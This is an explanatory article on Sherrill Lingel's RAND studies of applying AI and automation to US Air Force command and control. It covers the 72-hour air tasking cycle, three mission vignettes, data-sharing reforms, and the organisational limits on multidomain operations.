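# Sherrill Lingel's RAND analyses of AI for military command and control

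## Sherrill Lingel and the Air Force planning problem

Sherrill Lingel is a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit research organisation, and has studied how the US Air Force plans and directs its operations. In 2019 Lingel led a RAND team that looked for where artificial intelligence (AI) could help commanders run operations across air, land, sea, space and cyber. In *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (2020), Lingel, Hagen and colleagues argued that the Air Force's planning process, which nominally takes 72 hours, no longer suits the wars the Air Force might have to fight. They argued that faster planning would need new software, some of it AI, as well as better data and changes in organisation.

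### Lingel's work at RAND

In an earlier report on a related problem, *Methodology for Improving the Planning, Execution, and Assessment*, Lingel and colleagues proposed other ways of assigning surveillance aircraft to tasks and judging what different collection strategies achieve as conditions change. RAND's *Lance Menthe* page dates that work to 2008. Lingel also co-authored a study of how to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, listed on RAND's *James S. Chow* page, and a 2020 report on assessing whether space systems can carry out their missions, listed on RAND's *Brien Alkire* page.

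The closest forerunner of the 2019 study was a project for Pacific Air Forces, which ran from October 2015 to August 2016. In *Command and Control of Joint Air Operations in the Pacific* (2018), Alkire, Lingel and colleagues asked whether the regional commander should direct an operation personally or hand it to one or more task forces with their own staffs closer to the scene. They compared the two arrangements in a major war and in a disaster relief operation in the Philippines. For each, they estimated the staff required and measured features of the organisation chart, such as how many people report to one commander and how many layers separate the top from the bottom. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which participants identified the assumptions that had to hold for command to work.

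In the war scenario, the task forces needed 944 Air Force staff and participants identified ten risks, compared with 447 staff and four risks when the regional commander led directly. For disaster relief, the task forces needed 444 staff and direct command needed 253, and participants identified ten risks for each arrangement. Alkire and colleagues declined to say which arrangement was better and warned against generalising from these cases. They also knew of no satisfactory way to measure how much a headquarters' decisions contribute to the outcome of a campaign, which makes it hard to estimate what AI would add to those decisions. Their study did not evaluate communications and supporting systems in detail.

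Air Combat Command, which prepares much of the Air Force's combat force, commissioned the 2019 study from RAND Project AIR FORCE, the Air Force's federally funded research and development centre. The command asked for opportunities to apply AI, and automation more broadly, to deliberate planning, which means planning against targets chosen in advance. The team visited operations centres, interviewed their staff and other Air Force specialists, and analysed technical documents. In September 2019 it delivered a draft, which formal peer reviewers and Air Force experts then reviewed. Lingel wrote the public version with Jeff Hagen, Eric Hastings, Mary Lee, Matthew Sargent, Matthew Walsh, Li Ang Zhang and David Blancett. The technical analysis is in a companion volume that RAND does not release to the public.

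Lingel restated the argument in *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021), a paper for the Dubai International Air Chiefs' Conference. She wrote that armed forces must first do the "grunt work" of organising, securing and sharing their data before AI can do much for them. Webster (2021), in *Data and coding the new weapons in digital age of warfare*, reported that military chiefs at the conference also called for more collaboration and information sharing.

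### Command and control across domains

Command and control (C2) means the people, authority, procedures and systems a commander uses to direct forces. If a commander wants a bridge destroyed, C2 includes the officer with the authority to order the strike, the staff who choose the aircraft, and the radio link to the pilot.

Military planners refer to air, land, sea, space and cyber as domains, and a multidomain operation combines capabilities from several of them for one objective. For example, aircraft might attack a port while a cyber unit disrupts the port's communications. Lingel and colleagues acknowledged that armed forces have arguably fought this way for decades. But they argued that space is no longer safe from attack, and that planners now expect cyberattacks before any bombing begins.

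Joint all-domain command and control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's concept for directing forces in all domains through shared data. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divided the task into "sense", "make sense" and "act". Forces collect information from every domain, analyse it to understand and predict events, then make decisions and pass them on. The department expected AI to speed up the analysis, and it described JADC2 as an approach rather than a single system to buy. It later added "combined" to the name to include allies, changing the acronym to CJADC2.

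The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the concept more concretely. Its *Defense Command and Control* contrasts CJADC2 with "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst takes in information from different systems and enters it by hand. Under CJADC2, the data would arrive already integrated.

Lingel and colleagues reviewed briefings, articles and technical reports and found that, despite the official definitions, different communities used the terms to mean different things. The recurring ideas were using effects from one domain alongside or in place of those from another, sharing information between domains, and having a command framework that allows both.

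### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

An Air Operations Center (AOC) is a headquarters where the US Air Force plans, directs and assesses air operations. Lingel and colleagues listed thirteen, of which seven serve regions, including the 613th in Hawaii, and six serve functions such as airlift, space or cyber. AOCs can grow very large in wartime. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary of the invasion of Iraq, reports 1,966 people in the centre in Saudi Arabia on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. Only about 43 percent had formal AOC training.

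The centre's main product is the air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions. An AOC typically issues one every 24 hours, but each takes about three days to prepare. The air tasking cycle is the nominal 72-hour sequence from setting a commander's objectives to flying and assessing the missions. Alkire and colleagues set out a typical timetable for it.

Work begins at 0600 on the first day. By about noon, the Strategy Division has turned the commander's aims into written guidance, the air operations directive. Target nominations follow, and a targeting team works with the commanders and a joint board to merge them into one ranked list by about 1800 on the second day. Planners then build the master air attack plan, which matches aircraft and weapons to the targets, and need approval for it early on the third day. The staff complete the tasking order that afternoon and send it out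 by about 1800. Aircraft typically begin to carry it out at 0600 on the fourth day, and analysts assess the damage as the missions proceed.

The cycles overlap, so on any day the AOC is running one order and preparing the next two. The timetable is flexible. In peacetime a cycle may last a week, and in combat a cell for time-sensitive targets can task aircraft much sooner.

Coordination meetings take up much of the 72 hours. Specialists select aircraft and munitions one to three days ahead, to raise the chance of destroying the target and to limit the danger to aircrews and civilians. Commanders and lawyers review the plans at several levels, and coalition partners have to fit in their own operations. Lingel and colleagues thought the cycle worked well for fairly steady operations, such as a strategic bombing campaign or strikes on dug-in troops, and said the AOC had been very effective in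 the 1991 Gulf War.

### Why the team thought the cycle would fail

Lingel and colleagues expected that in a war with China or Russia, the United States would probably be on the defensive, trying to stop a plan the enemy had already set in motion. In their example, if the enemy can reach its objectives in 60 hours, a 72-hour cycle will not work well unless the plans drawn up beforehand are almost perfect.

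The 60-hour figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The comparison is also a little starker than reality, because orders already in preparation would still come out each day and controllers could redirect aircraft in flight. But staff would have begun those orders before the enemy moved. Redirecting aircraft is dynamic planning, which deals with targets that appear during operations, and the AOC has far fewer people for it.

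To show how much of an air war can depend on dynamic targets, the team cited the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where 79 percent of the aim points were against targets planned outside the tasking cycle. An aim point is the spot a weapon is supposed to hit. The figure comes from the U.S. Air Force summary, which lists 15,592 aim points struck in "killbox interdiction" and close air support, out of 19,898 in all. Those counts give 78 percent, but the accompanying chart has 79. In killbox interdiction, crews attack targets they find inside a designated area. In close air support, they attack enemy forces near friendly troops.

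The category is therefore a rough proxy for "planned outside the cycle". It is good evidence that crews often took off without a fixed target, but planners could have scheduled those flights in the normal way and chosen the targets later, so it does not show that the AOC replanned four-fifths of the air war at short notice. The same summary lists only 156 missions against the most urgent targets, such as Iraqi leaders and suspected weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other dynamic targets, for which controllers diverted aircraft already in the air. Iraq's air force was also weak, and a coalition that could keep aircraft waiting over Iraq might not be able to do so against China. Lingel and colleagues judged such flights inherently riskier and less efficient than missions with targets chosen in advance.

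AOC staffing is weighted heavily toward deliberate planning. The dynamic targeting cell belongs to the Combat Operations Division, and almost half of that division works on defensive operations. Staff in strategy, combat plans, surveillance and air mobility spend nearly all their time on deliberate planning. Yet for each dynamic target, staff have to arrange for a sensor to find it, choose a flexible mix of aircraft and weapons, clear the airspace, keep tankers available for aircraft that may loiter for hours and, where necessary, obtain approval to strike. The team found that people did most of this by talking to one another and searching separate databases. It concluded that the AOC had neither the staff nor the tools to handle large numbers of flights against dynamic targets, even if it could find enough targets.

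Air Combat Command had asked how AI could improve deliberate planning. The team went somewhat beyond that request, answering that the balance between deliberate and dynamic planning would have to reverse.

The software adds to the delay. Lingel and colleagues counted more than 40 applications in the baseline AOC, with thousands of machine-to-machine interfaces, spread across three to ten networks. The two most widely installed were Internet Relay Chat, a text messaging system, and office products, chiefly Microsoft Office. Planners relied on chat to coordinate and on office software to get around the limits of the specialised systems, but neither had any interface with the other AOC applications, so staff had to transfer information by hand. Many of the AOC's information systems dated from about 2000, and the Air Force had cancelled AOC 10.2, the upgrade meant to modernise them. Each centre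 had also adapted its systems to its own region or mission, so a repair that worked in Hawaii might not work in Germany.

The 613th AOC in Hawaii, which would support a war against China, and the 603rd at Ramstein in Germany, which would support one against Russia, both kept their people and equipment in unhardened buildings above ground. AOCs have to maintain backup sites, but the team expected a significant delay during any handover, and an attack could kill the people who best knew how to plan air operations in that region. Communications are also vulnerable because much of the military's long-distance traffic runs over leased commercial satellites. Officers in the Pacific already worried about getting plans from Hawaii to units in Guam, Japan and the Philippines.

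Moving the headquarters closer would solve only part of this problem. Alkire and colleagues had pointed out that a forward headquarters may depend less on long-distance links but may also be within range of enemy missiles. Faster software would not help if the building were destroyed, which is one reason the 2020 team linked its advice on AI to a more distributed form of command.

### What the team meant by AI

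Lingel and colleagues defined AI as "an academic discipline concerned with machines demonstrating intelligence". They noted that definitions differ over how a machine reasons and how it acts. It might reason exhaustively and logically, use simple rules of thumb, or imitate human reasoning, which can be suboptimal but adapts to circumstances. Machine learning is the subfield in which machines learn to perform tasks from training data or by practising in a simulation, rather than being given explicit instructions first.

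This broad definition includes neural networks, which adjust the connections between many simple units until they produce the right outputs; expert systems, which apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge; and planners, which solve scheduling and resource problems. The team added that simple automation may often be enough. That fits its diagnosis, since much of the AOC's delay comes from unconnected software, and connecting it does not require machine learning.

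For harder decisions, the team was encouraged by AI's success at games. AlphaZero had mastered Go, Libratus no-limit poker and AlphaStar the real-time strategy game StarCraft. Poker players cannot see their opponents' cards, and StarCraft players do not take turns, so the team saw each game as a step towards the conditions of military command. In 2021 Lingel cautioned that incomplete information, poor data and enemy action would still make such techniques difficult to use for some C2 functions. Predicting the status of aircraft in a theatre of operations looked easier.

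Both publications predate the general use of large language models, which can write, summarise and follow instructions in ordinary language. In 2020 the team's examples of language processing were Google Home and Amazon Echo. The team suggested that such software could extract intelligence from speech and text, or monitor chat and route useful messages to the right people. Because an AOC runs on chat and office documents, it has a great deal of text for language software to process, and the team's estimate of what that software could do there has probably dated more than its account of the planning problem.

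## Finding where AI could help in an operation

Lingel and colleagues first searched the AOC's existing work for tasks that software could take over. They then started from missions the Air Force might carry out in about ten years and worked back to the decisions, tools and data those missions would need. The public report's detailed proposals come mainly from the second search.

### Why the team started again

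For the first search, the team read the AOC's "mission threads", which are step-by-step descriptions of its work, along with other technical documents. They asked staff how they used products such as Microsoft Office and how highly classified the results were. They also used network mapping to look for places where automation or AI might fit. They found opportunities throughout the AOC's work, but space and cyber were largely disconnected from it, and the mix of classification levels made AI harder to apply.

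Lingel's team wrote that the approach "proved problematic" because it stuck to existing processes, including the 72-hour cycle they had found too slow. Software that shortened one planning meeting would leave that cycle in place, and a search of current tasks could not identify tools for operations the air operations center does not yet run. The team still thought the results might help the Air Force fix existing shortfalls.

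The missions for the second search drew on recent wargames, including a 2018 series held by Air Combat Command and the Army's Training and Doctrine Command. The wargames had suggested new ways of combining forces that would "purportedly" be cost-effective. The public report contains no test of that claim, so its case for any particular tool depends partly on whether the idea for the mission is sound.

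Lingel's 2021 conference paper has the same starting point. According to RAND's summary, progress would depend on identifying what the military's core missions need from C2 and on achievable plans for developing software.

### The procedure

The second search comes down to six steps:

1. Specify a mission and list what each domain could contribute.
2. Draw the sequence of decisions and actions as it might look in ten years.
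3. Mark the decisions that people would still need to make.
4. Mark the tasks that software could do.
5. Match each of those tasks to one or more kinds of AI.
6. List the data the tools would need.

The team called each mission a vignette, a short, specified scenario for working out what a commander would need. When they drew the future process, they assumed command would be more distributed and did not assume an AOC building would exist. They also considered what the Air Force would have to invest in algorithms, data and computing.

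The team marked steps where it "seems likely" that people would have to stay involved, but the public report gives no explicit test for separating human decisions from automated ones. The missions are set ten years ahead, but the team judged AI by what it could do in 2019 or soon afterwards, and acknowledged that this might underestimate later systems.

### Matching tasks to kinds of AI

The team used six categories of AI, citing a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

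| Kind of AI | What it does | Suggested use in C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Detects and classifies objects in images | Process and combine intelligence from several sources |
| Natural language processing | Recognises and translates speech and text | Extract intelligence and send chat messages to the right people |
| Expert systems | Apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge | Recommend ways to achieve an objective |
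| Planners | Solve scheduling and resource problems | Pair forces with targets and work out the timing |
| Machine learning | Learns from examples or practice | Learn tasks where expert knowledge is missing or the best tactics are unknown |
| Robotics | Combines sensing, planning and action in a physical machine | None given |

The team judged the first five clearly relevant because it could connect each to the work of commanders and their staff. It did not explain why it left out robotics. One plausible reason is that a headquarters mostly handles information and makes decisions, neither of which requires a robot. The forces it commands may well include robots, as the drone vignette shows.

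The categories overlap because developers can use machine learning, a general method, within any of the first four. Planners that play real-time strategy games rely on it, so knowing that a task needs a "planner" narrows the choice of software only a little. The team noted that automated planners, which start from a model of the world and a set of decision rules, already had many practical uses. Many military research programmes on C2 included an automated planner.

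This matching relied on broad categories. *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a structured way to compare a particular problem with a particular AI system.

### Suppressing air defences

In the air-defence vignette, US forces try to suppress or destroy a mobile surface-to-air missile system. This is traditionally an Air Force mission, but the team designed a version that uses several domains. Aircraft and satellites search for the missile system, and cyber specialists monitor the network connecting the enemy's defences. Decoys prompt the enemy to switch on the system's radars, and other aircraft jam them from a distance. Cyber operators might also insert false targets into the enemy's network, and Army rockets provide another way to strike.

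All of these capabilities existed in theory in 2020, but the team thought it very unlikely that commanders could combine them quickly enough. A modern missile system can typically turn on its tracking radar, fire, pack up and begin to move in 5 to 30 minutes.

Planning before the mission mostly ensures that the right forces will be available, so the team concentrated on what happens after the mission begins. Sensors detect a possible target, and a person decides whether to commit resources to it. If they do, software recommends a "play", a way of combining forces against the target, and then looks for aircraft, sensors and weapons that could carry it out. Software also sends messages and adjusts routes during the attack, and helps assess the result afterwards.

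The team suggested different techniques for different parts of this process. An expert system, or software that draws on simulations of many possible battles, might recommend the play. Finding available forces is partly a language problem, because useful details may be in a PowerPoint briefing or a chat message about when a cyber effect will take place. Software trained on military chat could also write orders and answer simple questions about them. The team thought longer conversations would be much harder but were unnecessary for this mission. Large language models have since made such conversations routine.

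Route planning was already well developed. Software could weigh exposure to enemy weapons against fuel use and other factors, and coordinate several aircraft so that they supported one another. The team thought assessment might be the part of the mission most ready for AI methods such as image recognition and language processing.

Choosing the best resource was harder, because using an aircraft for one task can make it unavailable for another. The team cited Craig Lawrence's work at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) on a marketplace for military capabilities, in which software acting for each unit offers that unit's sensors or weapons at a price, and the system matches them with commanders who need them.

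But there was no agreed way to value a supplier's resources, or even an agreed unit for doing so. It was unclear, for example, how many hours of a satellite's time should equal one rocket. The team argued that software could calculate these values in theory, because each supplier should know what tasks it is doing and the planning process should establish how important they are. That would require updating the priorities as the battle changed, and the values along with them.

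Another problem was the scarcity of real combat data. The team suggested that simulations and exercises such as Red Flag, a large Air Force combat exercise, could train algorithms similar to those that play StarCraft. But lessons from a simulation may not transfer to combat. A StarCraft program practises the same game it will later play, while a program trained against simulated missile crews learns how the designers expect those crews to behave, and a real enemy may act differently.

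More data may not be enough if the algorithm was built for another purpose. The team gave the example of an image-recognition network tuned to people, animals and cars in ordinary photographs. It might perform poorly when retrained to find military vehicles in satellite images, even with seemingly enough data.

Some delays in the process come from waiting for permission, and software would not remove them. In *Multiple Dilemmas*, Priebe, Ligor and colleagues (2020) examined a similar mission using F-35 aircraft, satellites, decoys and ground-based weapons. They noted that the Army normally keeps control of its long-range weapons to support its own operations, so the regional commander would have to direct it to support the air mission. Intelligence agencies control many of the surveillance satellites, so planners would need their approval too. A program could identify the best sensor or weapon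 in seconds, but the commander could still lack permission to use it. Commanders can settle some of these arrangements before a war, which may speed up the attack as much as a better algorithm would.

### Evacuating civilians after a nuclear disaster

The second vignette is an evacuation of civilians from a foreign country after a nuclear accident. Lingel and colleagues modelled it on the US response to the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima disaster in Japan, which included an operation to evacuate more than 7,000 US military families.

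The decisions follow much the same order as in the attack on air defences. Staff find the people who need help, choose a course of action, match aircraft and other transport to those people, and monitor the operation. The team placed evacuees in the "target identification" stage of its chart. It proposed a shared picture of the situation, a planner that could update routes, and software to judge which resources were suitable and what else they might be needed for. Other tools would write messages and indicate when the operation needed to change.

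The data are less similar. For an evacuation, staff need forecasts of where radioactive material will spread, information about medical services, and diplomatic clearances. They also need to know which aircraft are ready to fly and where to find radiation protection equipment. Some of this information comes from civilian groups and foreign governments that cannot use restricted military networks, so the team wanted a less detailed version of the shared picture that everyone could see.

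Parts of this system already existed. The All Partners Access Network, a Pentagon website, let outside organisations share information with the military. The team recommended giving it more computing power and filters for different secrecy levels. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI organisation, was developing tools called Fireline and Floodline to map the edges of fires and floods from video. The tools were for disasters inside the United States, but similar ones could be useful abroad.

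### Surveillance by hundreds of small drones

The third vignette starts with a new type of force, made up of hundreds of small, reusable drones that would watch an area of about 10,000 square kilometres. The team illustrated this with a map of the Taiwan Strait. The drones would fly and operate their sensors autonomously, but a strike would require combined detections from several of them. Air defences might destroy many drones, so crews at scattered sites would launch replacements.

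The team called the drones an "infestation" instead of a swarm because they did not have to move together like a flock of birds. It compared the effect to walking through a casino, where visitors know there are many security cameras but not which ones are pointing at them.

Hamilton and Ochmanek (2020), in *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments*, described a similar idea as a "targeting mesh". The mesh would have so many drones that it could locate targets even if a large share of individual observations failed. Their preliminary research suggested that if the drones were cheap enough to buy and launch, the United States could replace them faster than an enemy could shoot them down, until the enemy ran out of interceptor missiles.

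This mission can tolerate mistakes and losses, so it suits AI that works fairly well most of the time. Lingel and colleagues also expected simulated training data to be more useful here than in the air-defence vignette, because the two sides respond less to each other's moves. But an enemy could still hide its vehicles or use decoys, so developers would need to test whether the software recognised targets outside the simulation.

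The team listed several jobs for automation, including recommending which surveillance system to use, clearing airspace, scheduling launches and recoveries, and allocating long-distance bandwidth. Software could also alert the people receiving the data, adjust the drones' instructions and update their operating systems in flight.

The most unusual job was preparing technical settings for hundreds of identical aircraft, including those for recognising targets. Generating the settings did not look technically difficult. The team was less sure which headquarters should prepare the plan and who should have authority during the mission, and using AI would not settle either question.

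Lingel and colleagues thought resilient communications would probably be the main infrastructure concern, especially if the drones had to send data elsewhere for target recognition. Hamilton and Ochmanek, by contrast, described the mesh as a closed system that does not depend on the outside world. If the drones could do all the necessary processing on board, some of the bandwidth and updating tasks would matter less.

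### What the three missions have in common

The team compared the vignettes to find tools that might help with more than one mission. Its table contains ten tasks:

| Task for automation | Air defences | Evacuation | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared operating picture across domains and partners | Yes | Yes | |
| Recommend a play | Yes | | Yes |
| Identify available resources | Yes | Yes | |
| Choose resources at the lowest opportunity cost | Yes | Yes | |
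| Clear airspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write chat and other messages | Yes | Yes | |
| Plan intelligence collection | Yes | | Yes |
| Plan an evacuation | | Yes | |
| Plan strikes and support | Yes | | |
| Evaluate the operation and prompt changes | Yes | Yes | |

Of the ten tasks, only airspace clearance appears in all three missions. Seven tasks appear in two missions, and five of those are common to air defence and evacuation. The other two appear in only one mission each. The air-defence mission uses nine of the tasks, the evacuation seven and the drone mission three.

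A second table lists 31 data inputs. Ten appear in all three missions, including weather, airspace, rules of engagement and the location of friendly forces as shown in a common operating picture. Eleven appear in two missions and ten in one. Nine of those last ten, including medical services and forecasts of radioactive plumes, are for the evacuation.

Lingel and colleagues suggested that adding more missions to this exercise could help the Air Force set priorities. The counts can help identify tools and data that several teams might share, but they are a poor guide to what to build first because they don't include estimates of cost or benefit. A tool for clearing airspace might save a few minutes in three missions, while a better evacuation planner might save many lives in one. Priebe and colleagues concluded that multidomain concepts were still too unsettled to show which changes to C2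 mattered most. They recommended specifying the concepts and assessing their operational costs and benefits to guide investment.

Three missions are also a small sample. Adding a cargo flight or a submarine hunt could change which tasks look common. The team acknowledged that its examples did not cover the wide variety of missions the Air Force might take part in.

The table's entries depend on how the team divided up the work. It has no separate rows for launch schedules, bandwidth or the drones' technical settings, although the team discussed all of these as opportunities for automation. The drone mission therefore appears to need less new software than the accompanying description suggests. Airspace clearance, by contrast, ranks first by this count but is missing from the written lists of opportunities for air defence and evacuation.

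Counting the missions each tool serves can be misleading, as the common operating picture shows. The table lists the tool that produces this shared picture under two missions, but all three use a picture of friendly forces as an input, and elsewhere the team called a multidomain operating picture a capability common to all operations. Other tools would depend on the shared picture, which may be a better reason to build it early than the number of missions listed for it.

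The team also examined operational assessment separately, which measures whether a campaign is progressing towards its objectives. It thought AI could reduce the time staff spend collecting data and leave them more for analysis.

### The companion volume

Much of the supporting evidence is in the restricted companion volume, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare: Technical Analysis and Supporting Material* (2020). Edward Geist and Liam Regan wrote that volume with the public report's eight authors.

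According to Lingel and colleagues, the companion volume contains the method and results of the first search through AOC processes, details of AOC staffing and a review of earlier research. It also includes the full vignettes, how today's AOC would handle them, and more detail on the AI approaches and data needs.

Without that volume, readers can follow the logic of the procedure but cannot repeat the study. They cannot check how the team assessed the AOC's existing tasks, compare the present and future versions of each mission step by step, or examine the detailed reasons for matching a task to a particular kind of AI. The public report also does not estimate how much time each proposed tool would save, although faster planning is the main reason for building the tools.

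## Preparing the data, the organisation and the operators

The software for the three missions would depend on data that AOC staff often could not reach or had already deleted. Lingel and colleagues wanted commanders to observe events, decide and act in minutes instead of days. That would require computers to exchange information directly, which many of the AOC's computers could not do. The team's advice on preparing for AI therefore starts with how the Air Force stores and shares its data.

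### Coordinates that staff had to retype

On the floor of the Combat Operations Division, the team saw many airmen entering information by hand that already existed in digital form. In the team's example, target coordinates start out classified SECRET. A targeting team merges them with TOP SECRET information about the target, so the resulting document is classified TOP SECRET. It is then stored on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a network for top secret material.

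The combat operations staff work on a SECRET network, so they can't open the document, even though its coordinates are only SECRET. Someone has to read the coordinates from one terminal and type them into another. This takes time, and a mistyped digit could send a weapon to the wrong place. Software on the SECRET network can't use the coordinates until they are typed in.

The team's solution was a data lake, a central store that keeps data in raw form, tagged so that people and programs can find it. The coordinates would enter the lake with a SECRET tag and stay there unchanged. The targeting team could still use them in its top secret document, while the combat operations staff retrieved the originals over their own network. Nobody would have to retype the coordinates, and a route planner could read them directly.

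For this to work, the lake would need multilevel security, which lets one system hold data at different classification levels while showing each user only what they are allowed to see. An experimental operations centre at Nellis Air Force Base had already built a small example called OneChat, a chat program with one interface and a database that stored messages at several classification levels.

The tag makes the original coordinates available, but if the targeting team corrected them using top secret imagery, the corrected version would be new information. Someone with the authority to classify it would have to decide whether the combat operations staff could see it.

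### Saving everything

Lingel and colleagues advised the Air Force to "save everything", including draft plans and chat logs, because storage had become cheap and nobody could predict which data a future operation or algorithm would need. Most AOCs shared files through Microsoft SharePoint, and interviewees said staff deleted old files whenever it filled up.

Some newer software did not keep its data either. Kessel Run, the Air Force unit modernising the AOC's software, had built an application called Chainsaw to help staff plan aerial refuelling. Chainsaw was the unit's most widely used application, but it did not save the data that passed through it. The team thought a record of what planners did could help developers build a tool that suggested refuelling plans.

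Such a tool would learn mainly from operations the AOC had run, which were mostly peacetime flights and counterinsurgency. Even with every chat log from a quiet week, an algorithm would learn little about how to replace tankers after a missile attack. This is another reason the team also wanted simulated data.

Cleaning data takes more work than saving it. The team noted that data scientists spend most of their time on cleaning, for example by removing duplicates, correcting typing errors and converting units. Software can speed this up, but someone who knows the data still has to guide it. The team recommended data pipelines, which are programs that record each cleaning step and repeat it when new data arrive. For example, a data scientist and a maintenance specialist could work out once how to remove duplicate aircraft records, and the pipeline could then apply the same steps to each month's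 records.

Pipelines could also save staff time without any machine learning. During the Pacific Sentry 19-2 exercise, the cell that writes the master air attack plan spent two hours preparing slides before each commander's briefing. The slides followed a standard format, so the team thought commercial tools could generate them from current data. The public report gives figures for few delays, and this one comes from a single exercise. Some of the two hours may also have gone into checking the plan, which staff would still need to do.

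### The risks of a central store

A data lake would be a more valuable target for an intruder than one office's shared drive. Lingel and colleagues warned that its connections could create cyber vulnerabilities, and they called for integrity checks and safeguards against undetected intrusion. An intruder could alter data as well as steal it. If an enemy changed the recorded position of a tanker, every program that used the record could make the same mistake.

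The team compared building the data lake on the Air Force's own servers with building it in a commercial cloud. With its own servers, the Air Force would have full control of its data and could keep copies at each AOC, but it would pay more at the start and could not add capacity quickly in a crisis. A commercial cloud could expand almost at once, and the vendor would look after the hardware and much of the security. The team expected the Air Force to use a Pentagon-wide cloud contract, which was then under legal challenge.

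Under the cloud option, the lake would send cleaned data to local databases at each AOC. Those copies would matter a great deal in the Pacific, where the team feared attacks on long-distance communications. But they would go out of date once the link failed, so staff and software would need to know how old each item was.

Technology would not make people share data, either. Some information can't be released without its originator's approval, and data owners had no incentive to go through the slow approval process. The team wanted senior leaders to "free the data" by giving clear guidance on how to balance secrecy against operational needs. It also found that the Air Force already had many unconnected data lakes, which cost money and brought none of the expected benefits.

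### Lingel's "information foundation"

Lingel's argument in the 2021 conference paper centred on this preparation, which RAND's abstract describes as laying an "information foundation" of data that are tagged, easy to access, and secure in storage and in transit. The work is mundane and never finished, because it covers all the information the military needs for C2 across its domains, services and levels of command.

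Commanders and algorithms would use the same information. The data foundation is therefore a safer investment than any particular AI tool, because staff would benefit from finding the right coordinates quickly even if the AI proved disappointing.

The abstract also warns about the "lure" of AI, and Lingel was more cautious than the team had been in 2020 about applying techniques from games to war.

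Poker and StarCraft, like war, have hidden information and an opponent, but a program playing StarCraft has fixed rules and gets accurate, machine-readable data on whatever its side can see. An air planner may have an hour-old chat message about a friendly aircraft and a false radar track planted by the enemy. A better information foundation could deal with the old message, but it would not stop the deception. Lingel considered it realistic to improve current planning with automation and some AI.

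### Developing command, data and algorithms together

Lingel and colleagues identified the command structure, data and algorithms as three "enablers" of multidomain operations. The command structure covers how the Air Force organises, trains and equips its staff, and who may make which decisions. The team wanted the Air Force to develop all three around specific operations and revise them as exercises exposed problems.

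The process would begin with a wargame that suggests a new way of fighting. A tabletop exercise would then produce a first list of the authority, data and tools that commanders would need. Once the Air Force had met some of those needs, staff would try the idea again in command-post exercises and eventually with real aircraft. The results could change the authority, data or tools needed, or the operation itself. The team compared this to Agile software development, in which programmers release a small piece of software, collect users' reactions and adjust their goals.

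Suppose a tabletop exercise gave a local headquarters authority to launch replacement drones. That headquarters would then need airspace data and a scheduling tool. If a later exercise showed that it often lost contact with the AOC, planners might have to store more data locally or let the local commander make more decisions. A scheduling tool built only for the AOC would be of little use to the local headquarters.

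The Air Force's existing programmes were not coordinated in this way. Kessel Run's software platform had a standing security authorisation, so its new applications and updates did not need separate approval. Other developers faced a slow approval process. DARPA had created planning tools for the AOC under its RSPACE programme, but the Air Force could not field them unless Kessel Run rewrote them for its platform.

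Kessel Run had digitised only a small fraction of the AOC's work. Many of its requirements came from AOC staff, most of whom had never taken part in a war against a major power. The RAND team therefore worried that Kessel Run's applications would suit everyday needs better than a future war. Despite decades of research, few new C2 technologies had reached the AOC, and none of those used AI. The RAND team recommended standing authorisations for more software platforms and a single organisation to oversee the projects.

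The budget for fiscal year 2020 included $151 million for multidomain C2, of which $60 million was for a common software platform, $40 million for a data lake and $36 million for experiments. A year earlier, only one item, worth $14.9 million, had explicitly mentioned multidomain C2. None of the 2020 items was specifically for designing a new command structure, although the experiments may have covered some of that work.

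Waiting for exercises to settle each operation could delay useful software. Following the advice to save everything would partly reduce this delay, because the Air Force can start keeping and tagging data before it knows which operations will use them.

### Four obstacles that software cannot remove

Lingel and colleagues judged that adding automation and AI to the tasking cycle was probably necessary but would not be enough. They identified four other limits on multidomain operations.

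**Authority.** An air commander may know how to combine a cyberattack with an air strike but lack the authority to order the cyberattack. Cyber Command did not intend to give regional commanders control of its units, and the law might not have allowed it to. Cyber Command could support an operation while still setting its own priorities. Some space and cyber actions require approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President.

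**Schedules.** Air and ground forces may plan an attack for the next day, while cyber forces can spend weeks or years getting into an enemy network. Permission to use a particular cyber tool can then take several more weeks. Scheduling software can't shorten the time it takes to get into a network, but the team thought commercial products might help with smaller clashes, such as an air planning briefing that coincides with a shift change at the cyber centre. The organisations would still have to compromise.

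Because AOCs work differently, a change to Cyber Command's procedures that suited the AOC in Hawaii might not help the AOC responsible for the Middle East and could even make its work harder. Developers would have to adjust automated scheduling for each combination of organisations. The team's data policy offered a partial compromise by letting each AOC keep its own way of working as long as it produced data in a common format.

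**Communications.** Spreading command across several sites may reduce the damage from losing one headquarters, but it can also create new weaknesses in the links between them. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that the Pentagon should stop trying to connect "every sensor to every shooter" and instead aim to connect enough of them under combat conditions, assuming that disruption is normal. Applying this to the team's proposals would mean testing the tools with broken links and old data, since a planning tool that works only with complete information could fail when commanders most need it.

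According to the team, these problems persist because no single organisation can fix them, the work takes longer than any one leader stays in post, and some organisations have little incentive to change. People also disagree in good faith about the trade-offs, as when a regional commander wants control of a scarce cyber unit that other regions may need. The team saw no quick fix and called for sustained attention from the most senior leaders.

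### Whether operators would trust the advice

Personnel questions came up in the team's site visits and interviews, though they were not a focus of the 2019 study. The team expected the Air Force to need more data specialists, as well as operators who understood the capabilities of every domain. As computers took over the transfer of information, staff would have more time to assess and plan.

Distrust of AI was a common theme during the visits to AOCs. The public report does not record how many people expressed it or which systems they had in mind. The team also observed that operators and commanders had little routine exposure to AI, so many may have been judging technology they had never used at work.

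Lingel and colleagues called for training that would give operators "appropriately calibrated trust", meaning that they rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. If a program schedules tankers well but often mistakes decoys for missile launchers, an operator should usually accept its schedules but check the targets it identifies.

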